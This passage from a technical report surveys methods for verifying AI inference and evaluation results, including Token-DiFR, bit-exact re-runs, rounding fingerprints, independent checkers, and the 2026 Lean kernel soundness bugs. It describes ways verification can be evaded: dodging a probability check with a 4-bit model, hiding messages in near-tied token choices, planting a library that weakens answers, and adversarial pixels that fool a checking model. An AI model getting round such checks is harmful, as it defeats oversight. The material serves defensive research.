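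*DiFR*'s main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the way models choose tokens. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A seed, the starting value of the random number generator, determines all these random numbers. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, rounding is almost the only honest reason for them to choose different tokens. The check has five steps:

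1. The provider hands over its output and the seed.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the whole output into a reference implementation, which computes the scores at every position in one pass. This is often three to five times faster than generating the text.
3. At each position, the checker adds the same random numbers and finds the token that the reference would have chosen.
4. The checker subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for the reference's token.
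5. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs.

If ℓ is a token's score, g its random number and T the temperature (a setting that controls how much the randomness counts), the gap is

(ℓ(r) + T·g(r)) − (ℓ(p) + T·g(p)),

where r is the reference's token and p is the provider's. Suppose the reference's totals are 7.10 for "Paris", 7.08 for "France" and 4.10 for "Rome". An honest provider whose rounding happens to favour "France" has a gap of 0.02 at that position. A provider running a cheaper model might choose "Rome", with a gap of 3.00. In most of the honest runs, about 98% of tokens or more matched exactly and had a gap of zero.

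The researchers tested three open models, changing one thing at a time. One change was 4-bit quantization, which stores each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. This cuts the memory needed by about three quarters, so a dishonest provider could use it to save money, but it can make the answers worse.

The researchers report the results as AUC, short for "area under the curve". If a checker takes one batch of tokens from an honest provider and one from a provider that made a change, the AUC is the probability that the second batch looks more suspicious. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a high AUC may still raise too many false alarms, so they also calculated a version of the AUC that counts only thresholds at which fewer than 1% of honest batches raise an alarm. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

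| What the provider changed | AUC, 300 tokens | AUC under 1% false alarms, 300 tokens | AUC under 1% false alarms, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.9993 | 0.9768 | 1.0000 |
| Stored intermediate results in 8 bits | 0.9218 | 0.5866 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.4977 | 0.4975 |

The method detects 4-bit weights very well, but at this false-alarm rate it misses the small change in temperature even with 10,000 tokens. Honest runs of this model on different GPUs already varied enough to hide that change. When the checker used the same type and number of GPUs and the same inference program as the provider, it detected every change within a few thousand tokens.

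Averages can also hide rare changes. In another test, the provider's software chose at random between the two best tokens 1% of the time. The average gap didn't reveal this on the hardest model. When the researchers counted only rare large gaps, they detected the change perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A checker who doesn't know what kind of tampering to expect should therefore calculate several statistics.

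They also tried to defeat a simpler check, which measures how probable the provider's tokens are according to the reference. They ran a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature until the average probability matched that of the honest model. The simpler check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit weights.

In November 2025 the researchers checked five companies that host the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each. Groq and SiliconFlow closely matched the settings they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the gap. A large gap therefore shows that the provider's setup differs from the reference, but it doesn't prove that the provider cheated. The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it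 on closed models.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that a checker doesn't have to tolerate noise at all. Standard inference software usually performs the same additions in the same order as long as its setup stays the same. Cankaya ran two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, without modifying them. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when these conditions were the same:

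- the model of GPU;
- the versions of all the software;
- the quantization format and the code that handles it;
- the way several GPUs divide the calculation between them;
- the batch size.

Different cards of the same type gave identical results, even at two different cloud companies. The number of requests in a batch affected the results, but the content of the other requests did not. Most of the conditions that affect results don't change while a service is running, so a provider would mainly have to record one extra number at each step, the batch size.

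The exceptions were a few quantized models, whose code lets parallel processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. One quantized version of Qwen 3 8B gave repeatable results with vLLM's usual code for that format, but not with the older code vLLM uses when the usual code is turned off.

A checker doesn't need the same GPU to re-run a computation. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. The program has to copy the chips' approximations of certain functions, in one case by using a 4-gigabyte table of the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input. Cankaya compared the program with real GPUs on the attention step of Qwen 3 4B, which relates each token to earlier ones. For a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million values matched exactly. Cankaya also tested a complete pass through the model. The program doesn't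 yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, or some closed NVIDIA code that occasionally handles short texts.

### Rounding errors as a fingerprint

Rounding errors can also reveal which software and hardware did the work, because different setups add in different orders. If a provider claims to have added 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right but reports a total of 0, the claim is false, because that order gives 1. Running a language model involves billions of additions, and an internal value near the end depends on nearly all of them. The provider can store just a hash of that value. The checker repeats the computation with the claimed GPU, software and batch size, and compares hashes.

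If the provider claims to have processed four requests together but the result matches only a batch of eight, the provider probably ran four more without reporting them. Re-running could expose hidden work this way under an agreement between rivals. But in some of Cankaya's tests, a batch of five gave exactly the same result as a batch of four, so one hidden request would have gone unnoticed.

The same applies to software versions. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the GPU that Cankaya tested. The method detects only changes that affect these values. Code that stole passwords while the model ran, as the malicious version of Trivy did during scans, would not change the fingerprint.

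*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) studied only matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computing in a language model. NVIDIA documents only part of how its chips do this, so the researchers gave the chips sums in which large terms cancel and worked out the order of addition from the small terms that survived. The A100 adds the first eight products to the running total and then adds the next eight, while the newer H100 adds all sixteen at once. Both cut off excess digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

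In *Hawkeye*, Badash and colleagues' CPU program matched the chips on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices in their test. They need to know only which GPU did the work, whereas Cankaya also needs the software versions and the batch size, because *Hawkeye* reproduces what happens inside the chip and a whole model also depends on how the software combines the chip's results. Badash and colleagues leave whole models to future work. They also give a four-term sum that comes to 0 on an L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an A100. They found that both chips' matrix units have the same structure, so this difference remains unexplained.

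*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) allows only one setup, so there is no need to imitate others. Every party uses the same type of GPU and the same container, a package holding the software and everything it needs, identified by its hash. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, every output hash matched. Between an A100 and an H100, none matched, although the token scores differed by only about 0.0000001. The team's special code ran at 95–98% of normal speed. During testing, they also traced some mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by switching on error correction.

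In one service, a customer who disputes an answer can ask a committee to re-run the request, and a provider whose output doesn't match loses part of a deposit. The service is restricted to one GPU type, though this may become less necessary. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes code for the most common kind of model layer that produces bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that adds numbers in the same order however many GPUs share the work.

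### Training

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. A rounding difference in an early step affects all later ones, so two runs normally end with different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that nobody can check a trained model by repeating the training and comparing hashes. A clean re-run won't match a model that was backdoored during training, but it wouldn't match an untampered model either. Cankaya's results cover only inference. Training code more often lets processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which can change the rounding.

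This is still true of nearly all published models, but Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the problem when they call training inherently non-reproducible. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train so that repeated runs give bit-identical results, even though this can cut speed by up to 37.9%.

*Open-1B* (2026) describes a small language model that outsiders can check in full. Its developers published the training data, the code and a copy of the weights from every 100th training step. A checker can start from one of these copies, repeat the next 100 steps on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the next copy. Supporting these checks made matrix multiplication several times slower than with standard software. *CertiSum* (2026) removes much of this slowdown for training in a 4-bit number format. Its method gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and is often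 faster than ordinary 16-bit training.

If large developers adopted these methods, a mismatch would become real evidence of tampering. A checker would still need the training data and the saved weights, which most commercial developers keep private.

### Evaluation programs that score the same model differently

Even if a model always gave the same answers, two evaluation programs might score it differently. The program sets the wording of the task, the tools the model may use, the number of steps it may take, and how the final answer is found in the model's text. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) notes that a program can mark a multiple-choice question by letting the model write an answer or by checking which option the model gives the highest probability. The method can change which of two models looks stronger, and papers often don't say which one they used.

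A model's score can depend heavily on the program that runs it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard evaluation setup and 55.4% with Anthropic's program, Claude Code. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested models in seven agent programs, which let a model use tools over many steps. The gap between the best and worst programs was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen.

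Differences are usually smaller for simple question-and-answer tests. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares the published scores of other teams' models with scores from its own testing program. The median difference over 18 evaluations was about two points. But on the coding test HumanEval, the model Dream-7B scored 57.9 according to its makers and 44.5 in the new program, mainly because the two programs generated and processed the answers differently.

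These differences make it harder to detect a replaced evaluation program. In the invented example, the altered Gauge lowered Heron's score by 19 points, from 31 to 12. If two agent programs ran Heron separately, a 19-point gap would look suspicious next to the usual 5 to 9.5 points, but it would be well within the gap for Qwen. An attacker could lower a score by five points without attracting attention.

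Gauge and Plumb avoid this problem because they score the same saved answers by the same rules. In a real evaluation, it would help to use two checks. One would re-run the model to confirm that it produced the saved answers, and the other would score those answers with two separate programs. If a second model does the grading, as Inspect allows, the checker has to re-run that model too.

### False alarms and missed tampering

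A test that tolerates noise needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold catches more tampering but raises more false alarms. When tampering is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms, as with harmless mismatches in rebuilding. If 1% of batches come from providers who have tampered with the model, and 1% of honest batches raise an alarm, about half the alarms will be false even if the test catches every altered batch. The checker can then re-test the flagged providers with larger batches, in which random rounding noise mostly averages out.

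Larger batches don't help when honest runs differ systematically from the reference. In the Token-DiFR tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run in Transformers had an average gap of 0.06 from the vLLM reference, while a dishonest run in vLLM with 4-bit weights had an average gap of 0.05. Any threshold on that average that caught the dishonest run would also flag the honest one. The researchers left the Transformers runs out of their main results for this model, and say that users must decide for themselves whether to accept such differences. A customer choosing a provider can reasonably do that, but a regulator would need to settle the question before accusing anyone.

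Tolerance also lets a dishonest provider hide small changes within the permitted noise. Cankaya worries that a provider could send secret messages through the choice between nearly equal tokens, or do unreported work on the same machine, and blame any discrepancy on rounding. Exact comparison removes that excuse, but any unrecorded detail can then cause a false alarm, such as a software update that nobody logged or a memory fault like the one Alves and colleagues found.

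Token-DiFR is probably good enough for a customer who wants to know whether a host is using a cheaper version of a model, and at temperature zero it doesn't need the seed. But a host could cheat on the temperature-zero test by running the proper model only at that setting. Exact comparison is better when the checker expects determined cheating and can demand complete records.

### When both machines have the same altered library

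All these methods compare a provider's computation with a trusted one. Suppose an attacker replaces the download of a popular inference library with a version that makes Heron give weak answers to hacking tasks. Gauge would then correctly report a low score. The table shows the likely results when only the provider installs the altered library and when the checker installs it too. It assumes both use the same type of GPU and the same settings. None of the studies tested an altered library on both sides, so the entries are inferences from how the methods work.

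| Check on Heron's answers | Only the provider has the altered library | Both have it |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Alarm, if enough tokens change | No alarm |
| Exact re-run with the same library version | Mismatch | Match |
| CPU program that imitates the genuine library | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Library's hash against a rebuild from clean source | Differs | Differs |

If both sides have the altered library, a bit-for-bit match shows only that they ran the same code. The fingerprint would also match, because the checker would be comparing the altered library with itself.

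*EigenAI* is particularly exposed to this. Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud. That holds when a provider departs from the approved container, but if the container itself holds the altered library, every honest verifier will reproduce the false answer. The committee's protected hardware would correctly attest that each member was running the approved container. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar danger further down the supply chain. Training and serving software often start from the same ready-made package of system software, such as one NVIDIA distributes, so one change there can reach both.

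Token-DiFR works best when the checker's GPU and inference program match the provider's, but matching them also makes it more likely that both have the same altered code. Using a different inference program would reduce this risk, but the honest Transformers run shows that the mismatch can make an honest provider look worse than a dishonest one.

Cankaya's CPU program avoids much of this problem because it imitates the GPU libraries without running them. If one of those libraries had been malicious when Cankaya was writing the program, its changes would have caused unexplained mismatches between the CPU and GPU results. Cankaya would have had to copy the malicious behaviour into the program by hand to make the results agree.

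## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail separately

When an attacker alters one verification tool, a second tool written from scratch, as Plumb was, is unaffected, and so is Cankaya's CPU program. Separately written tools should also have different bugs, which matters because an attacker who knows of a bug that two tools share can get a false verdict from both without replacing either.

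In N-version programming, engineers write several versions of the same program. They have used it where a wrong answer could kill people. In the Gothenburg area, for example, Swedish State Railways compared the results of two signalling programs and turned the signals red if the results differed. The method works best if different authors make different mistakes, but the classic test of that assumption found evidence against it.

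### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same Pascal program without discussing it with each other. The program, part of an imaginary missile defence system, takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults.

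Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each run produced 241 values, and they counted it as a failure if any value differed from the reference implementation's. Six programs never failed, the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

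The researchers found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing catch the careless mistakes that only one person makes, and that the remaining ones come from the difficulty of the problem.

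Voting still cut the average failure rate from 0.07% for one program to about 0.004% for three. If the 27 programs had failed independently, their published failure rates would have given a rate of roughly 0.0001% for three.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and his former students Michael Lyu, Mark Joseph and John Kelly rejected the result. They objected that students had written the programs by a casual process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also thought the six-page specification, which one student had implemented in 327 lines, left little room for diversity. In their own later experiment at UCLA, teams wrote six programs in six languages from a 64-page specification. Among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

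In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures coincided. Its long specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which would make the programs more alike. As for the programmers' inexperience, one of the Irvine programmers had worked professionally for more than ten years, and that programmer's program had failures that coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

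A NASA-led group that included Kelly repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

The objection about size is stronger. Knight and Leveson themselves say that their result applies to small pieces of a large system and may not extend to other problems.

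### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written entirely separately can still fail together, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let d be the chance that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on a particular input. Two separately written versions then both fail on that input with probability d². To find the probability for a random input, average d² over all inputs. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

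P(both fail) = mean(d)² + variance(d).

Assuming that the programs fail independently leaves out the variance term. That term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in practice.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with d = 0.5, so that each version has a 50% chance of failing on them, and that no version fails on the rest. The mean of d is then 0.5%, so independence predicts that two versions both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. The actual figure is 1% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, a hundred times as much. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the chance that the second also fails is 50%, not the 0.5% that independence predicts.

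| Versions | All fail, if failures were independent | All fail, with 1% hard inputs | Majority fails, with 1% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.0025% | 0.25% | – |
| 3 | 0.0000125% | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| 5 | Under 0.000000001% | 0.031% | 0.5% |

Each extra version only halves the chance that all of them fail. Majority voting does not help here, because on a hard input every version is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority. If d were above 0.5 on the hard inputs, adding versions to the vote would make the result worse. When a checker answers only "accept" or "reject", two versions that fail on the same input give the same wrong answer, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

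In a milder example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that most inputs were easy and that even the hardest caused only 10% of versions to fail. If versions failed independently, a voting system would need five of them to fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under their model, it needed 17.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people write by different methods, for example in different languages. Each method has its own difficulties, d_A and d_B, and the formula becomes

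P(both fail) = mean(d_A) × mean(d_B) + covariance(d_A, d_B).

The covariance can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example, suppose that 1% of inputs are also hard for method B, with d = 0.5. If these are the same inputs that are hard for method A, both versions fail on 0.25% of inputs, as before. If half of them are the same, both fail on 0.125%, and if none are, the two versions never fail together.

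Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the covariance was positive in the Knight and Leveson data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call a contrived case. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative value in a real project. They also warn that a very different second method can still be a bad choice, because if its program is much less reliable, the pair may be worse than two programs written by the better method.

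The result still helps in choosing a second checker. Gauge and Plumb apply the same rules to the same text, so both could misjudge an answer in an unexpected format. A third program might run the model's solution on a test machine instead of checking the text. It would also make mistakes, but probably on different answers.

### Checkers written by language models

Writing a program several times used to be expensive. An institute can now have a language model write five versions of Plumb in an afternoon, so it is important to know whether those versions would fail separately.

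Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding agents, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, including all 11 written with OpenAI's Codex, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

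Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the expected overlap involves the one very bad program. Among the Rust programs alone, 419 inputs caused shared failures when about 5 were expected, and the Pascal programs also had 419, with about 3 expected. Using different languages didn't prevent shared failures, since 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once failed on exactly the same inputs.

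The main shared mistake was in two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This seems right for two other conditions, where the specification allows two ways of comparing angles that give different answers in borderline cases. But the question about circles is clear, and the programs got the geometry wrong.

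The researchers also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and the worst failed 419 times. Voting removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program made but left the shared mistake in place.

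This is one small problem whose specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions in training. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. It leaves out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The table shows the voting groups' gain as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent.

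| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% | 37% |
| All from one style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

An institute that asked one model for five versions of Plumb could therefore expect about a quarter of the benefit that fully independent programs would give. Asking for unconventional solutions would hardly help, but adding another model would. The best pairing tested, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of that benefit with five programs. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The strongest models now available are well ahead of those tested and would presumably fail less often on such problems.

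An attacker who had tampered with a model that writes several checkers could also put the same weakness into all of them, whatever language they are written in. None of these experiments used a tampered model, so they measure only unintentional mistakes.

### Errors that different models share

An institute that uses a model to grade evaluation answers might have models from several companies grade the same answers as a check. The evidence suggests that the models would often be wrong on the same answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, but on different questions.

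It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer errors. In the programming study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same base. Its main test used multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Answering such questions is closer to what a grader does than writing programs is. An institute choosing graders would do better to measure how much their errors overlap on its own questions than to assume that two well-known models fail independently.

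### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Nearly all these figures come from inputs that weren't chosen to cause failures, but an attacker who submits work to a checker can look for the hard inputs. In the worked example, two versions both fail on 0.25% of random inputs, but on a hard input they both fail 25% of the time. If the checkers are public, the attacker can do better by trying inputs on private copies until both programs fail. The attacker needs only one such input, so it hardly matters how rare they are.

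The circle mistake, for example, affected only about 0.04% of random inputs, but anyone who knows about it can choose a flat triangle and a suitable radius that make every program with the mistake fail at once. The 27 programs that never failed in the 2026 experiment may have similar faults. A million successful random tests show that failures on random inputs are rarer than about three in a million, but they give little assurance against someone who is searching for an input that causes a failure.

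Nogueira and colleagues came a little closer to this situation by testing edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On their scale, where 0 means independence, the overlap between failures rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. The tests were still standard ones, written without studying the programs' weaknesses. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) went further with AI agents that operate a computer. They altered the pixels of an advertisement so that a model reading the screen gave a false answer designed to look right to a second model checking it.

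Defenders can search for faults too, and people who write separate checkers for Lean proofs do. Running two programs on millions of awkward inputs is a good way to find faults that only one of them has. It can't find a fault they share if both give the same wrong answer, because there is no disagreement to investigate.

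## Adversarial testing: independent checkers of proofs and neural networks

In 2026, people and AI models spent months looking for false statements that proof checkers would accept. Their main target was Lean, the proof checker that AI companies use most. They found soundness bugs, which let a checker accept such statements, and nothing suggests that anybody planted them. But a bug in the official release reaches every user's copy, just as a replaced download would, so it also tests cross-checking as a defence.

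### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof begins as source code that names the techniques to use. Lean expands this into one long expression containing every step, and the proof kernel checks the expression. During the expansion, Lean also runs any code that the author has put in the file. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post by Thomas, a Lean programmer, and Max, a security specialist, describes how a dishonest author could use this. For example, the code could change the meaning of the command that states the theorem, or tamper with the Lean installation on disk.

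Lean can export the expanded statements and proofs to a data file that contains no runnable code, so another program can check a proof without running anything its author wrote. Nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, works this way.

Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for suspect proofs, needs two files. One comes from the person who wants the proof and contains the statement. The other comes from the solver and contains the same statement with a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then:

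1. builds and exports both files inside a sandbox;
2. checks that the statement, and every definition it uses, is the same in both exports;
3. checks that the proof assumes no axioms beyond a permitted list, normally Lean's three standard ones;
4. replays the solver's export through the Lean kernel, and through Nanoda if the user has switched it on.

If the institutes in Oslo, Nairobi and Seoul each run Comparator with only the Lean kernel, a bug in that kernel gives them all the same wrong verdict, as the replaced download of Gauge did. To get a different verdict, they would have to run a kernel with different code as well.

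### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean's developers run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests such kernels on invalid proofs, which they should reject, and valid ones, which they should accept. Developers of other Lean software were already using the site early in the year. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes how CSLib, a library of formal computer science, periodically exports its entire contents for the Arena's checkers to examine.

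In late November the Arena had 36 entries, tested on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The official kernel, Nanoda and 25 others accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some gave no verdict on a few. The other nine each accepted between one and six. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, although they are written in five languages, including C++, Rust and Fortran. In the programming experiments, too, using different languages did little to prevent shared mistakes.

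There are fewer independent designs than entries. Several programs appear in two or three versions, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an earlier entry as a fork of Nanoda. The scores also make the checkers look better than they are, because most of the invalid proofs exploit known mistakes, and a checker's author can download the tests and fix the program until it passes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the Arena counts Nanoda's crashes as rejections because it can't distinguish the two.

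Two kernels can disagree without either having a bug. The Arena has 30 further tests for which it accepts either answer. On one of these, the official kernel rejects a proof that the fastest checker accepts.

Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to running a second checker, which can be faster than the first. The largest test is Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose export takes up 5.9 gigabytes. The official kernel needs 33.7 minutes of processor time to check it, Nanoda needs 16.0 minutes and the fastest entry needs 63 seconds.

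### July: a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Exploiting the bug required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks already worked. The bug did not affect Comparator.

The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and the Lean kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

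Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then wrote a postmortem, excerpted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug was a missing check on definitions that build a type out of another type containing it, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel generates a simpler helper definition and checks that. If the original had a parameter that none of its parts used, the helper omitted it, and the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for that parameter. An author could therefore hide a meaningless expression there and later use it to prove anything.

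Nanoda did check the place that the Lean kernel skipped, but versions more than about a week old lacked a different check. When an expression extracted one component from a structured object, such as the second number of a pair, those versions did not confirm that the object was of the type the expression named. Kumar's proof contained such an expression in the place that the Lean kernel skipped, so it passed both programs.

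Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug, and Bailey's program had the fix, about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only users who had installed the fixed version were protected. Pinning Nanoda to a known hash, the precaution that worked against the Trivy attack, would have kept the faulty version in place.

Kumar does not seem to have intended a lasting deception. According to the LessWrong post, the disproof was a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a proof checker that is itself formally verified. Anyone who read the proof closely, including Claude, could find the trick. Lean would have rejected the bad definition in ordinary source code, because the part of Lean that expands source code checks the parameter, but the proof bypassed that check by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

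The developers then examined the kernel more widely. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July (Lean, 2026). Two of the five survive the export step, so Comparator would have accepted a false proof that exploited either one unless the user had also enabled an outside kernel such as Nanoda.

### August: a false proof that Nanoda accepted too

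Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported three more ways to make Lean accept a contradiction. The notes for Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, describe the fixes (Lean, 2026).

Nanoda caught the first of them. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal. Its test never treats different expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to detect a true equality. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had found and combined them. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it treated A as equal to C, even where a direct test would have failed. Its answer could therefore depend on earlier checks, and a crafted proof could exploit the inconsistency. An OpenAI agent produced two such proofs, and Nanoda rejected both.

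Another bug was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A counter that tracks how many places refer to an object could overflow, which let a proof corrupt the kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use the Lean runtime. A kernel written in Lean would not have this protection, even if its author wrote it independently.

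The remaining bug led both Lean's kernel and Nanoda to accept the same bogus proof. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, so the kernel must stop anyone from extracting data from a proof. If one proof could yield 0 and another proof of the same statement 1, then 0 would equal 1 in Lean. To enforce the rule, the kernel tests whether an expression is a statement. In some unusual cases the test got stuck, and the kernel treated the expression as a non-statement, which switched off the protection, when it should have rejected the proof.

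| Fault in the official Lean software | Nanoda's verdict on a proof that used it |
|---|---|
| Unused parameter not checked (July) | Rejected by the newest version; a week-old version accepted it because of another bug |
| Equality depended on earlier answers (August) | Rejected |
| Counter overflow in the runtime (August) | Not affected |
| Stuck test for statements (August) | Accepted |

The developers don't explain why both kernels had the same fault. Nanoda may have adopted the official kernel's method, or two programmers may have overlooked the same rare case. The first explanation seems at least plausible. Thomas complains that Lean's rules are still partly defined by whatever the official kernel accepts, so anyone who writes a new kernel has to learn some of them from the old one. The official kernel also contained a second copy of the faulty test, which the developers had to fix separately.

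### Coincidence, shared design and deliberate search

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, use the July case to attack machine-checked mathematics in general. They write that Nanoda failed to detect the false Collatz proof "due to shared architectural blind spots". The developers' accounts don't support this. According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, and de Moura calls the two bugs unrelated.

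VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, reports that the official kernel also failed to check the type named in an expression that extracts a component, much like the old Nanoda. The two programs were therefore probably more alike than "unrelated" suggests. Still, Nanoda examined the parameter that the Lean kernel skipped, and the updated version rejects the proof. DeMillo and Lipton's description better fits the August case, in which one oversight fooled both programs.

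lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean, which Mario Carneiro and others are trying to prove correct. It also had the July bug, because it includes a port of that part of the official code. Lean's developers believe that it did not have the August bug that fooled Nanoda.

When three kernels check the same proof, the result can depend on the voting rule. In July, the official kernel and lean4lean would have accepted the false proof, and an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected it. In August, the official kernel and Nanoda accepted the false proof, and lean4lean would probably have rejected it. A majority vote would have approved both proofs, whereas requiring all three kernels to agree would have stopped the first and probably the second.

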